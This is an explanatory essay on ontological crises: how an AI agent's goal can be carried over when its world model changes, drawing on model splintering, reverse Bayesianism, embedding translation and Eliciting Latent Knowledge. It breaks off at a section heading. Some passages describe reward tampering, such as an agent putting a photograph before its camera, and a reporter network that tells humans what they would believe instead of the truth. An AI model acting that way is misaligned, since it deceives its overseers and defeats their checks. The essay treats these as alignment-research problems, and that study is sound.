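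Nearly all natural carbon is carbon-12, which has six protons and six neutrons. Carbon-13, the second most common isotope, has seven neutrons, and carbon-14, which occurs only in traces, has eight. Carbon-14 decays into nitrogen with a half-life of about 5,700 years, so an agent that wants diamond to last has a reason to avoid it, based only on its old goal and the facts. Carbon-13 is stable and forms the same bonds as carbon-12, but it is slightly heavier. Whether that makes it worse material for a diamond depends on what the diamonds are for, so further experiments on the nucleus won't settle the question.

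For a diamond maximizer, the question seems arbitrary. It is more serious for an agent whose goal is to protect people and whose old model contains only people and things, if that agent then discovers chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have brain areas like those of humans but a smaller frontal cortex. They can reason about means and ends and feel empathy, but they have no recursive language. The agent could know all of this and more without learning how much it should care about them.

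A stochastic φ could map a chimpanzee to "person" with probability 0.6 and to "thing" with probability 0.4. That would produce a utility, but the 0.6 would represent a decision about value rather than uncertainty about the animal, because the agent already knows its anatomy and abilities. The problem arises even if the agent never meets a chimpanzee. Once the agent's model describes minds as made of parts, it can represent beings with only some of those parts, and any translation of "person" implies a value for each of them.

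### One successor or several

Some old concepts survive a change of model without this difficulty. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong discusses what happens when the concepts behind a goal break down, which he calls model splintering. Energy had one real successor after relativity, but temperature had at least two: the physicist's quantity, defined by how energy changes with entropy, and the sensation of hot and cold. Armstrong suspects that physics makes the problem look too easy, since people may have discarded other possible successors.

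De Blanc's temperature regulator has this problem if its programmers wanted people in the room to be comfortable. Its old model might not distinguish the air's temperature from how warm the room feels. A new model that includes humidity would distinguish them, so the regulator would have to choose between the two.

Armstrong formally distinguishes between refactoring and splintering of a reward function when the model changes. His definitions use a map from part of the new model onto all the old states, as in his generalised models. A refactoring is any reward function on the new model that agrees with the old one wherever the map applies. The old reward function splinters if it has no unique natural refactoring.

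Suppose the old reward was the number of carbon atoms in diamond, and the map covers only new states in which all the carbon is carbon-12. One refactoring of the reward counts the atoms. Another divides the diamond's mass in atomic mass units by 12. They agree in every state the map covers. For 1,200 atoms of carbon-13 diamond, the first gives 1,200 and the second gives about 1,300, so the reward has splintered. If carbon-13 did not exist, the new model could include neutrons without making the two refactorings disagree.

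The refactoring has to be "natural" because otherwise any new object would splinter every reward. For example, another refactoring counts every atom except those in one newly discovered stone. Armstrong excludes such functions by requiring simplicity, which depends on how one describes the states, as it does in the choice between maps.

The same scheme applies to the line of 100 positions. If the map covers all 100 positions, the staircase is the only refactoring. If it covers only 0, 10, 20, ..., 90, the staircase and x/10 are both refactorings, because they agree at those ten positions. How much of the goal is left undetermined therefore depends on how many new states the designers think the old model already described.

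Splintering does not always force the agent to choose between candidate rewards. Armstrong proposes a measure of how much expected reward the agent loses because the candidates disagree. Each candidate is given a weight. The measure is the weighted average of the best expected results the agent could get by pursuing each reward alone, minus the best it could get by pursuing the weighted mixture. For the staircase and x/10, the difference is zero because 99 is a best position under both.

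Suppose one plan produces 1,200 atoms of carbon-13 diamond and another produces 1,250 atoms of carbon-12 diamond. The second plan is best by count, scoring 1,250, and the first is best by weight, scoring 1,300. If the two measures are equally likely to be right, an agent that knew the right one would score 1,275 on average. Under an equal mixture of the two, either plan scores 1,250, so the agent loses 25 on average by not knowing which measure is right.

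### What stays fixed when awareness grows

Decision theorists have studied a similar problem, in which a person becomes aware of possibilities they had never considered. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, start with a set of acts and a set of consequences, and each state specifies the consequence of every act. Utilities belong to consequences, so the consequences correspond most closely to the states of a world model.

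Suppose an agent can heat a lump of carbon or press it, and knows of two possible consequences, diamond and graphite. Either act could have either consequence, so there are four states. Its awareness can then grow in two ways:

- It discovers a new consequence, such as fullerene, a form of carbon with hollow molecules. There are now nine states: the original four and five in which at least one act produces fullerene.
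- It discovers a new act, such as firing a laser at the lump. There are now eight states, because each of the original four divides in two according to what the laser would produce.

Karni and Vierø assume that the agent maximises expected utility at each level of awareness, and add axioms to connect the levels. One requires the agent to keep its ranking of lotteries over the old consequences. Another applies when the agent discovers new consequences. If two acts have the same results in all the newly added states, the agent must rank them as it did before the discovery.

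They prove that the new utility function extends the old one. If diamond was worth 10 and graphite 4, they still are, up to the choice of zero and unit. The ratio between the probabilities of any two old states stays the same. If the four old states had probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the five new ones receive 0.2 in total, the old probabilities shrink to 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. The name comes from reversing ordinary Bayesian learning, in which the agent rules out states and the probabilities of the remaining ones grow in proportion.

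For new acts, a similar axiom ensures that the probabilities of the pieces of each old state add up to that state's old probability. The axioms do not determine how the probability is divided, so a state with probability 0.4 might split into two with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.2, or 0.39 and 0.01.

In a later paper, Karni and Vierø say that the person keeps their attitudes to risk and their beliefs about the relative likelihood of old events. The original result assumed that every state the person had considered possible remained possible, which is often false for an agent whose old model was wrong. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the result to discoveries that rule out some old states.

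### New states with no old counterpart

Reverse Bayesianism is most useful for new states that correspond to nothing in the old model. De Blanc's φ must give every new state a distribution over old ones, so fullerene would have to count as some mixture of diamond, graphite and no carbon, with a utility between 0 and 10. Karni and Vierø's result suggests that the designers can instead leave φ undefined for fullerene and give it a utility of its own. The agent's preferences among lotteries over the old outcomes will not change, whatever utility they choose.

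That freedom can matter, because a discovery may be much better or worse than anything in the old model. Karni and Vierø give the example of syphilis, which they say was unknown in Europe until the discovery of the New World. Europeans already knew that sex could transmit disease. A map that sent syphilis to the most similar familiar disease would have given it that disease's utility, however much worse syphilis was.

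But the axioms do not determine the number, so fullerene could be worth −1,000 or 1,000. They also don't require the agent to keep its attitude to risk. Suppose the designers made the agent cautious about diamond, so that it prefers one diamond for certain to an even chance of two or none. If it comes to value fullerene, the axioms allow it to take gambles with fullerene that it would refuse with diamond.

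Karni and Vierø's theory similarly does not specify the probabilities of new states. They argue that standard Bayesian theory doesn't specify a person's prior probabilities either, and that both can be inferred from the person's preferences. This is reasonable for a theory that describes people, who already have preferences about the new outcomes. An agent in an ontological crisis doesn't yet have such preferences, so the probabilities can't be inferred this way.

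If programmers try to avoid the gap by adding a catch-all state, "anything else", to the old model, the agent must still decide how to divide that state's value among the new states in its fibre. If "anything else" has utility 2, every unforeseen discovery starts out worth 2, whether it is a new disease or a cure for one. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends a view of belief related to the catch-all approach, that all growth in awareness refines possibilities the person already had, and that orthodox Bayesian theory can handle it.

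### Splitting an outcome

Karni and Vierø study two kinds of growth in awareness, but neither splits an old consequence into finer ones, as when diamond divides into carbon-12 diamond and carbon-13 diamond. *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) includes this case. Its axioms imply that outcomes that survive a change of awareness keep their utilities, apart from changes in the scale's zero and unit. They do not connect the utility of a split outcome to the utilities of its parts. So an agent could value diamond at 10 before it learns about isotopes, and afterwards value carbon-12 diamond at 3 and carbon-13 diamond at 2, while graphite stays at 4 and no carbon stays at 0.

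This looks irrational, because every diamond was one or the other all along. Dietrich rules it out with a stricter condition, which he calls classical. It requires the utility of a coarse outcome to be the probability-weighted average of its parts' utilities. The averaging condition on fibres is the special case with equal weights.

Dietrich doubts that the classical condition describes real agents, since it requires them to evaluate an outcome as if they knew about parts they cannot yet conceive of. The doubt also applies to the programmers who gave diamond a utility of 10. They were not averaging over isotopes they had never heard of, and may have been thinking of the only kind of diamond they knew.

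### Does the category keep its value, or the familiar case?

In the debate about reverse Bayesianism, *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) describes two cases that have the same form but seem to need different treatment.

In the first, you are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear someone singing in the shower and assign a probability of 0.5 each to Bob and the landlord. Then you realize there may be a second tenant. Until then, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" had the same probability. Keeping all the old ratios would keep these two equal, so the probability that the second tenant is singing would have to be zero. The sensible response is to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely and move some probability from each to the second tenant.

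In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The probability of heads should stay at 0.5, and all of Stonehenge's should come from the lion. The table shows both cases with a probability of 0.2 for the new possibility.

| Case | Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 |
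| Shower | Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Shower | Other tenant | not considered | 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin | Tails with a lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Coin | Tails with Stonehenge | not considered | 0.2 |

In the shower example, the probabilities of the familiar individuals keep their ratio, and the probability that a tenant is singing rises to 0.6. In the coin example, the category "tails" keeps its probability, and the familiar lion loses some of its own. Mahtani argues that no formal restriction on the rule could give both answers, because the two cases are formally identical.

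*Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, by Steele and Stefánsson, reaches a similar conclusion using other examples. In one, you know that a cinema will show either a thriller or a comedy in a foreign language, and you then realise that the language could be easy or difficult. You think the owner is simple-minded and would choose easy language, which you associate with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely relative to a comedy, although you have only divided the old possibilities more finely. One could save the rule by splitting this into two steps, a growth of awareness that preserves the ratios and then a separate change of belief. Steele and Stefánsson reject this because nothing would prompt the second step. They conclude that there is no general notion of conservative change when awareness grows.

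Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies by dividing the process differently, so that a person first revises the set of possibilities and then extends their beliefs to it. Roussos argues that Mahtani's cases show the need for a theory of the first stage before anyone can state a rule for the second. There is still no agreed rule, and Pettigrew writes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* that epistemologists lack a satisfactory account of how beliefs should respond to new awareness, although they have a well-developed one for new evidence.

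The same choice arises for utilities. Suppose again that carbon-13 diamond is worth nothing, and that the programmers knew only about carbon-12 when they gave diamond a utility of 10. If diamond as a category keeps its value, as tails does, then with equal weights carbon-12 diamond rises to 20 so that the average is still 10. If carbon-12 diamond stays at 10 instead, the average falls to 5. The averaging condition requires the first option, while Armstrong's refactorings require the second if the map covers only carbon-12.

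How value is divided affects what the agent does. Suppose it can either take graphite, worth 4, for certain, or gamble on getting carbon-12 diamond and otherwise get nothing. It will prefer the gamble if the chance of getting the diamond is above 40% when the diamond is worth 10, or above 20% when it is worth 20.

Mahtani's explanation of the two cases suggests where to look for an answer. She argues that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered, and that these attitudes show up as dispositions. Suppose the singer shouts that both she and Bob are tenants. A first-time visitor to what looks like shared accommodation would be only mildly surprised, while a close friend who had often stayed in the small flat would be astonished. Neither had thought of a second tenant, but their reactions show that they already had different attitudes to the idea.

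Two programmers could write the same utility function over the old model and yet value the new states differently. If told that some diamonds contain an extra neutron in every nucleus, one might still count them as diamonds, while another, who wanted the stones for an experiment that needs pure carbon-12, would object. The agent cannot recover this difference from U and φ.

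## Can the map be learned from data or from people?

The structure of two models often leaves φ undetermined, so an agent or its designers may need other information to choose a map. It could come from the evidence that made the agent change its model, statistical patterns that the two models share, or the judgements of people who know what the old states meant.

### The evidence that changed the model

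De Blanc's agent constructs φ from two finished models. One objection is that an agent will usually have a map already, because the evidence that justifies a new theory tends to show how it relates to the old one. Special relativity is an example. In Newton's physics, a relative velocity can be any number, while in relativity it must lie between −c and c, where c is the speed of light. But relativity also explains how to combine velocities. If a ship moves at velocity u and launches a probe forwards at velocity v relative to itself, the probe's velocity is

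(u + v) / (1 + uv/c²).

Newton's answer was u + v, which is almost the same at everyday speeds.

But even for relativity, more than one map is plausible. The obvious φ sends each velocity to the same number. This preserves speedometer readings but not the effect of launching a probe, because two successive launches at 0.5c give 0.8c in relativity and c in Newton's physics. Another φ sends a velocity v to its rapidity, c · artanh(v/c). This map changes the readings but preserves the dynamics, because rapidities add exactly as Newton's velocities did. The velocities 0.5c and 0.8c have rapidities of about 0.55c and 1.10c, so the second launch doubles the rapidity. If the old goal was to travel at 0.7c, the agent should travel at 0.7c under the first map and at about 0.6c under the second.

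A more general method uses the agent's records. If the agent has kept its old model, it can run both models on the same history of actions and readings. Each history gives a pair of beliefs, a distribution b₀ over old states and a distribution b₁ over new ones, and the agent can look for a φ that makes φb₁ close to b₀ for every history. For the diamond maximizer, the experiments that revealed the nucleus used samples the agent had already classed as carbon, so the pairs match atoms of type 6 with six-proton nuclei.

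This method also copies the old model's mistakes, because the agent learns how its old model would have classified things, not what the programmers meant by diamond. Suppose that whenever the agent examined zirconia, a stone that resembles diamond but contains no carbon, its old model gave "diamond" a probability of 0.9. The new model distinguishes zirconia from diamond. The best fit to the records then maps zirconia to "diamond" with probability 0.9, so if diamond is worth 10 and no carbon is worth 0, zirconia is worth 9.

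The objection to de Blanc is weakest for models that engineers train from scratch. A physicist who proposes a new theory usually explains why the old one worked as well as it did, but training a neural network adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts well, without relating its internal states to those of an earlier model. Records can still supply pairs of old and new states if someone kept the old data and both models accept the same inputs, which rules out new models that use different sensors. Records also don't cover situations that the agent has not yet met.

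### Matching two models without pairs

Without shared records, the agent has to rely on structure alone, as de Blanc intended. The largest tests of this idea use text embedding models, which turn text into vectors (lists of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Separately trained models usually produce incompatible vectors. Learning to translate between them is easy with pairs of vectors for the same texts, but Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learned to translate without any pairs in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*.

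Their main experiments used five embedding models. Three of them build on the language model BERT, and the other two build on T5 and RoBERTa. For each pair of embedding models, their program, vec2vec, received a million vectors from each, computed from different texts. It learned to translate in both directions through a shared space, with training that rewarded four things:

- A second network should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones.
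- A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should return unchanged.
- So should a vector that goes to the other model and back.
- Translation should preserve how similar the vectors are to one another.

The round trip to the other model plays the same part as de Blanc's φ⁻¹.

Jha and colleagues tested a translator by translating the vector of a new text and finding the closest of the target model's vectors for thousands of texts. They counted the translation as correct if the closest vector belonged to the same text. Between the three BERT-based models, untranslated vectors already matched correctly at least 99% of the time, so success there is weak evidence that a translator works. Between models built on different language models, untranslated vectors matched correctly about 0% of the time. The table gives vec2vec's results for those harder pairs. CLIP is a sixth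 model, trained partly on images.

| Test | Number of candidates | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the same source as the training data | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Translation to or from CLIP | 8,192 | 0–72% |

Training was also unreliable. For one pair of unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs from different random starting points reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed. Jha and colleagues used the best of several runs, but an agent with no pairs could not measure accuracy, so it would need another way to recognise a good run. Accuracy also fell with less data. In one direction, it was 92% with a million vectors from the source model, 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000.

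*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) presents a simpler and more stable method. The program sorts each model's vectors into 20 clusters and calculates how similar that model's clusters are to one another. It then looks for the pairing of clusters that makes the two models' tables of similarities agree best. After repeating this 30 times, it uses the paired clusters as landmarks to match individual vectors, fits a rotation to the matches, and refines the result. With about 26,000 vectors from each model, it matched 96–100% of new texts correctly. It took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec needed one to seven days on a graphics processor. For one pair of models, it sometimes found a worse solution, with about 90% accuracy.

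The resulting map is linear, so its success is more informative than a match found by an unrestricted map would be. Dar also tested the linear map on texts that the program had not used.

These results support de Blanc's first requirement, that structure alone should determine φ, by showing that this can work when the structure is rich and irregular. The topics in a large collection of text are not interchangeable like the four identical rooms in the ring, so the similarities between them can be enough to identify each one.

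However, the programs used more than the structure of the two models. In both experiments, the two sets of texts came from the same source, so each topic was about equally common in each set. De Blanc's matrices contain no such information, and an agent may not have it. Suppose two states behave alike, but one was common when the agent learned its old model and the other was common when it learned the new one. A program that matches states by frequency will swap them, and the agent will pursue the wrong one.

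The embedding models also did not differ about the world in any way comparable to an ontological crisis. The researchers could check every translation because both models had received the same texts, while an agent that has discovered nuclear physics has no such matched pairs to check against. Even at 98% accuracy, one text in fifty gets the wrong match, which could be enough for an optimiser to exploit.

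### Do separately trained models converge?

Matching by structure will work more widely if different models tend to learn the same structure. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks grow, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from text and others from images. As evidence, for 1,024 captioned images, they found the ten nearest neighbours of each image in a vision model and of each caption in a language model. Stronger language models shared more of these neighbours with vision models.

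Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with more data in *Back into Plato's Cave*. With 1,024 examples, one vision model and one language model shared on average 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours, against about 0.1 by chance. With 15 million examples, they shared 0.08. For a picture of a car in a small collection, the nearest neighbour in both models may be the only other car, but in a large collection it may be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model. Two vision models, or two language models, still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of each collection, agreement between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew. They concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise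 the details differently. Longer captions improved agreement only up to between 100 and 250 words.

Researchers also disagree about whether models converge in their overall layout or only in which items are neighbours. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. They estimated this effect by shuffling which items corresponded and recalculating the scores. After they corrected for it, measures of overall similarity largely stopped rising with model size, but agreement on which items were neighbours kept rising. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that those measures differ in kind as well as in scale, since some compare distances and others only relations.

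Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the correction can remove the trend. Gröger and colleagues had corrected the highest score over all pairs of layers. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, overall similarity still rose with the size of the language model, so they regard global convergence as an open question. They attribute at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found to the test, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection. This explanation is compatible with models agreeing on categories but disagreeing on details.

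The evidence favours goals defined by broad categories when an agent moves from a text-based model to a camera-based one. The goal "have a car" is more likely to survive the change than a goal that depends on distinguishing between two similar cars. The theory of natural latents gave a similar reason to prefer coarse goals.

### A translator or an imitator?

People could supply labelled examples, which structure alone doesn't provide. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies what happens when designers use human answers to train a translation. Its example is a system that guards a diamond in a vault. A neural network called the predictor takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. To do this well, it may represent facts that the camera doesn't show, such as whether a thief has tampered with the camera. The designers therefore train a second network,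 the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?"

A reporter that could answer every question in human terms would amount to a state map from the predictor's model to the human one. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of this work, describes learning such a map as the core difficulty. Christiano and colleagues cite de Blanc's paper as earlier work on the problem.

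The designers train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to answer correctly. Two different kinds of reporter would do well on these. A direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
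|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief openly takes the diamond | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

If the training data contains only cases like the first two, both reporters score perfectly. Adding harder cases can make matters worse, because if a person wrongly answers "yes" in the third case, training penalises the direct translator and rewards the simulator. The agent that learned to value zirconia made the same kind of error, with its old model in place of the human.

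Designers could try adding a training rule that favours the direct translator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses several proposals that reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. A simulator should give the same answer whenever the video looks the same, while a direct translator's answers should change with hidden differences. But a simulator can satisfy this rule by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. Suppose a person who watches a video is 70% sure that the diamond is there, and it is there in 70% of such cases. The simulator can answer "yes" at random 70% of the time. Its answers then vary as much as the direct translator's, but only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of them are right. If this simulator is simpler and faster than direct translation, a preference for simple or fast reporters makes the problem worse.

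The problem remained open in 2025 and 2026. Lang and Forré's 2025 survey of related work cites several studies in which a linear function of a language model's internal activity predicts whether a statement is true, sometimes even when the model's own answer is false. The survey also cites other interpretations of these findings. The probe might detect what people generally believe instead of what is true, and these differ only where people are wrong. Restricting reporters to linear functions excludes many trivial maps, but a linear reporter could still detect human opinion.

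Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a system honest if it accurately reports its beliefs about the world. One obstacle is that if two reporters give the same answers to every question people can check, no amount of data from those questions can distinguish them. Designers would need a further assumption, for example about how a direct translator works internally.

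### Correcting for what people believe

Human feedback can still be useful when people make mistakes, provided that designers know what those mistakes are. Lang and Forré represent this knowledge as a belief model with four parts:

- a set of features, such as whether a program contains a security flaw;
- an ontology Λ, which specifies how strongly each feature is present in each possible course of events;
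- a feature belief function E, which specifies how strongly the person believes each feature to be present after each observation;
- a space V of reward weights that the person might attach to the features.

The true value of a course of events is the sum of its features' actual strengths, each multiplied by the weight the person gives that feature. The person's feedback uses the same weights but applies them to the strengths the person believes the features have. If designers know the belief model, they can infer the weights from the feedback and apply them to the actual strengths.

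Suppose a person judges programs by two features, validity and security flaws, with weights v and f. The person misses a flaw in one valid program, so the feedback is v. If the person never notices a flaw in any program, f never affects the feedback, and the designers could end up rewarding flaws. But if the person notices the flaw in another valid program, the feedback there is v + f, and the designers can subtract v to find f. The mistake about the first program does no harm, because the designers know that the person missed the flaw.

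In general, Lang and Forré show that feedback leaves exactly this ambiguity:

Λ(ker E ∩ V).

Here ker E is the set of weights that produce zero feedback on every observation. Adding such weights to the true ones doesn't change the feedback the designers see, but it may change the value of what actually happens. If the expression contains only zero, the feedback determines the person's values for every possible course of events, and the model is complete.

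Designers will rarely know a person's exact belief model, so Lang and Forré introduce a weaker condition. One belief model covers another if, for every choice of weights in the second, some choice of weights in the first gives the same values and the same feedback. If the designers' model is complete and covers the person's, the designers can recover the person's values without knowing the person's features.

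Their theorem states that the designers' model covers the person's exactly when there is a morphism between them. This is a linear map Φ that takes the person's weights to allowed weights in the designers' model and leaves all values and feedback unchanged. In symbols, with hats for the designers' model, every set of weights R in V must satisfy

Λ̂(ΦR) = Λ(R) and Ê(ΦR) = E(R).

It is enough for some linear ontology translation Ψ, from the designers' features to the person's, to correctly translate both the actual and the believed feature strengths. Φ is then the transpose of Ψ.

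The human simulator has a legitimate use under the requirement about beliefs, because the designers need one description of what happened and another of what the person thinks happened, and the same Ψ must translate both. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activity of a large AI model for the first description. For the second, they suggest prompting the model to think like a human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and have not tested it. They note that a prompt may change what a model writes without changing its internal representations in the same way. Their theorem requires exact covering, and they leave an approximate version to future work.

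### Symmetric rewards in a 2×2 grid

Lang and Forré illustrate covering with a robot hand and a button in a two-by-two grid. The hand and the button can each be in any cell, so there are 16 states. The hand starts diagonally opposite the button and takes three actions, each either a press or an attempt to move up, down, left or right. Moving into a wall has no effect. The true reward is 1 for each press with the hand in the button's cell and 0 for everything else.

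The person watches from below and sees which column the hand and the button are in, but not which row. They see presses but not attempted moves. They assign equal probability to every course of events that fits what they saw.

The person doesn't care which way round the grid is, so their features ignore rotations and reflections. This leaves three kinds of position: the hand and the button share a cell, are in adjacent cells, or are diagonally opposite. The designers also know that only presses can earn a reward. There are therefore three unknown weights, s, a and d, for a press in the same, adjacent and diagonal positions, and three observations are enough to find them.

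| What the person sees | Positions they consider possible during the presses | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Three presses, with hand and button in different columns | Diagonal | 3d |
| One action with no visible effect, then two presses | Diagonal (2/3) or adjacent (1/3) | (4/3)d + (2/3)a |
| One action with no visible effect, then a move into the button's column and one press | Adjacent (2/3) or same cell (1/3) | (2/3)a + (1/3)s |

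The fractions in the second row come from the three moves that keep the hand in its column. A wall blocks two of them, leaving the hand diagonal to the button, and the third moves it beside the button. In the third row, the hand then moves sideways, so it ends up beside the button if it was diagonal to it, or in the button's cell if it was already beside it.

With the true rewards, the feedback is 0, 0 and 1/3. The first row gives d = 0, the second then gives a = 0, and the third gives s = 1. This removes the ambiguity, even though the person never sees which row the hand is in.

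The designers can describe all 16 states separately instead of using the person's three kinds of position, provided that they allow only rewards that stay the same when the grid is rotated or reflected. Their model then covers the person's. The morphism gives each state the reward for its kind of position, which is U∘φ, where φ maps each state to its kind.

If the designers drop the symmetry assumption, the ambiguity returns. An extra reward of 1 for pressing with the hand directly above the button and −1 for pressing with it directly below would always average to zero in the feedback, because the two positions look the same from underneath and the person considers them equally likely. The 16 states form eight pairs of mirror images like this, and the designers can't learn from the feedback how the rewards within a pair differ.

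In the ring of four rooms, symmetry produced several maps that gave different goals. Here symmetry helps, because the designers assume that the person's values have the same symmetry as the grid. They cannot test this assumption with the feedback. If a person liked presses from above as much as they disliked presses from below, all their feedback would be zero, and designers who assumed symmetry would conclude that the person didn't care about pressing.

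## Can an agent keep its goal without a map between states?

Old records, human feedback and the structure of the two models can all leave φ undetermined. Some researchers have therefore looked for goals that an agent could keep when its model changes, without using φ.

### Goals about sensor readings

De Blanc gives AIXI as an example of an agent that avoids ontological crises by having a goal about its sensory input. AIXI is a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, proposed by Marcus Hutter. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses actions to maximise the total reward it expects. It receives this reward as part of its sensory input.

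Suppose a goal gives each sensor reading r a utility u(r). A state s of any model then has the utility

Σᵣ A(r | s) · u(r),

where A(r | s) is the probability of reading r in state s. The model's output matrix supplies these probabilities and so does the work of φ. Every model includes one anyway, and the agent can test it. If the matrix is wrong, the agent will sooner or later see readings it didn't expect, while a mistake in φ may never produce a surprise. This is a real advantage of goals about sensory input.

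De Blanc objects that designers care about the environment, not the readings, and he also warns that the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces its reward signal. A better world model can make this problem worse. An agent that knows only about the objects in a vault can keep a diamond in view by guarding it. Once its model includes the camera, it may discover that putting a photograph in front of the lens produces the same readings with less effort.

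A change of sensors, which de Blanc's method could not handle, is a problem here too. The function u does not assign a value to a new reading, so somebody has to decide how that reading relates to the old ones.

### Predicting with the new model and valuing with the old one

An agent could also predict with the new model but judge outcomes with the old one. Wei Dai, who described the robot that collects spare change, thinks people do roughly this. They keep their everyday picture of the world and their values, and use physics only when a formula improves a particular prediction. An engineer can use thermodynamics to calculate how long a house will stay warm and still care about warm rooms. Dai considers this clever because nobody has to decide which particle movements count as pain, or which count as oneself.

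However, the new model predicts new states, and the utility function takes old ones. An agent without an explicit φ could connect the models through their shared sensor readings. It would use the new model to predict the readings a plan will produce, then use the old model to infer an old state from those readings.

In the corridor, this fails almost immediately. If the agent starts at the left end and takes three steps right, the new model predicts the reading "neither" three times. The old model gives that sequence zero probability, so the agent can't use that model to work out where it would be.

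Suppose we make the old model more tolerant by giving each step a 1% chance of failing and leaving the agent where it was. The agent can now interpret the readings, but the result depends on its route.

| Route | New cell reached | Old cell indicated by the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps right from the left end | 3 | Old 3 (99%) or old 2 (1%) |
| Two steps left from the right end | 3 | Old 2 (99%) or old 3 (1%) |
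| Three steps right from the left end | 4 | Old 3 (99.5%) or old 2 (0.5%) |
| One step left from the right end | 4 | Old 3 (100%) |

If the programmers gave old cell 3 a utility of 1 and the other cells 0, new cell 3 is worth 0.99 to an agent that came from the left and 0.01 to one that came from the right. The agent is still using a map, but from histories of readings instead of from states. Nobody has written this map down or checked it, and it gives the same place two different values. It also has the same weakness as goals about sensory input, because an agent relying on an old model that doesn't include the camera would count a photograph of a diamond as a diamond.

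People manage with such an arrangement because their everyday concepts fit nearly everything they encounter. The arrangement gives no answer in cases that physics allows but everyday thought never had to cover. For example, neither the everyday concept of oneself nor any formula from physics will settle whether an exact copy of a person counts as oneself. People can put off deciding because they rarely face such cases. An agent that searches through a huge number of unusual plans is much more likely to reach one where the decision matters.

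### When heat turns out to be moving particles

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* defends a default rule for such discoveries: if X turns out to be made of Y, value Y as you valued X. Its main example is an imaginary version of humanity that wants the outside world to be warm for its own sake. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. People might despair because the universe contains no fundamental heat, only particles that make their nerves fire. The article favours a different conclusion, that heat has parts, scientists have found them, and warm water is as good as it ever was. A warm summer is still better than a cold winter, just as the sky looked the same after astronomers changed their theories.

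The article presents the default rule as a claim about what people should value. Heat consists of moving particles, but this fact gives no reason to despair unless one also assumes something about value, such as that only fundamental things are worth having. The default rule is a competing assumption about value.

Consistency can't be used to choose between an agent that has lost all interest in warmth and one that values the motion of particles, because neither wants to change its values. The article therefore addresses people who have not yet made up their minds. It argues that giving everything a utility of zero is not a sensible way to resolve their confusion, and suggests asking what they would have valued if they had always known what heat was.

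A program has no undecided intuitions to appeal to. The diamond counter returned zero when it found no carbon in its new model, so its designers would have had to build in the default rule. But to apply the rule, the agent must know that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons plus their electrons, which is part of φ. The rule gives a reason to use the translated utility U∘φ instead of a constant, but the agent still has to get φ some other way.

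It needs a further choice when one old concept covers two different things. Suppose people had counted both the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as warmth, then discovered that the two are physically unrelated. By default, both keep their value, but this doesn't determine how much chilli is worth one fireplace. People might also decide, after learning the difference, that they no longer care about chilli heat in the same way. The article allows for this but gives no rule for it.

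An agent faces a different choice if its old concept depended on a mistake. Suppose people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and came to value the fluid. After learning that caloric doesn't exist, they could look for the thing most like it, perhaps electricity. The article suggests that they could instead "rewind" to the liking for warmth they had before adopting the theory, and attach that liking to moving particles.

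A search for φ that uses only the structure of the models can't rewind in this way. It looks for whatever in the new model behaves most like caloric, which might well be electricity. To rewind, the agent would have to know why the programmers valued caloric, and the utility function doesn't record that.

Sometimes an agent has no earlier source of its values to go back to. The article imagines aliens who innately trust a Hive Queen and feel that she is all-knowing. If they learn that she isn't, they could accept commands from queens who merely know a lot, or try to build a queen who knows as much as possible. Both options would preserve some of the original value, and the default rule doesn't determine which is better. An agent that has only its hand-written utility function is in a similar position.

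### Valuing propositions instead of worlds

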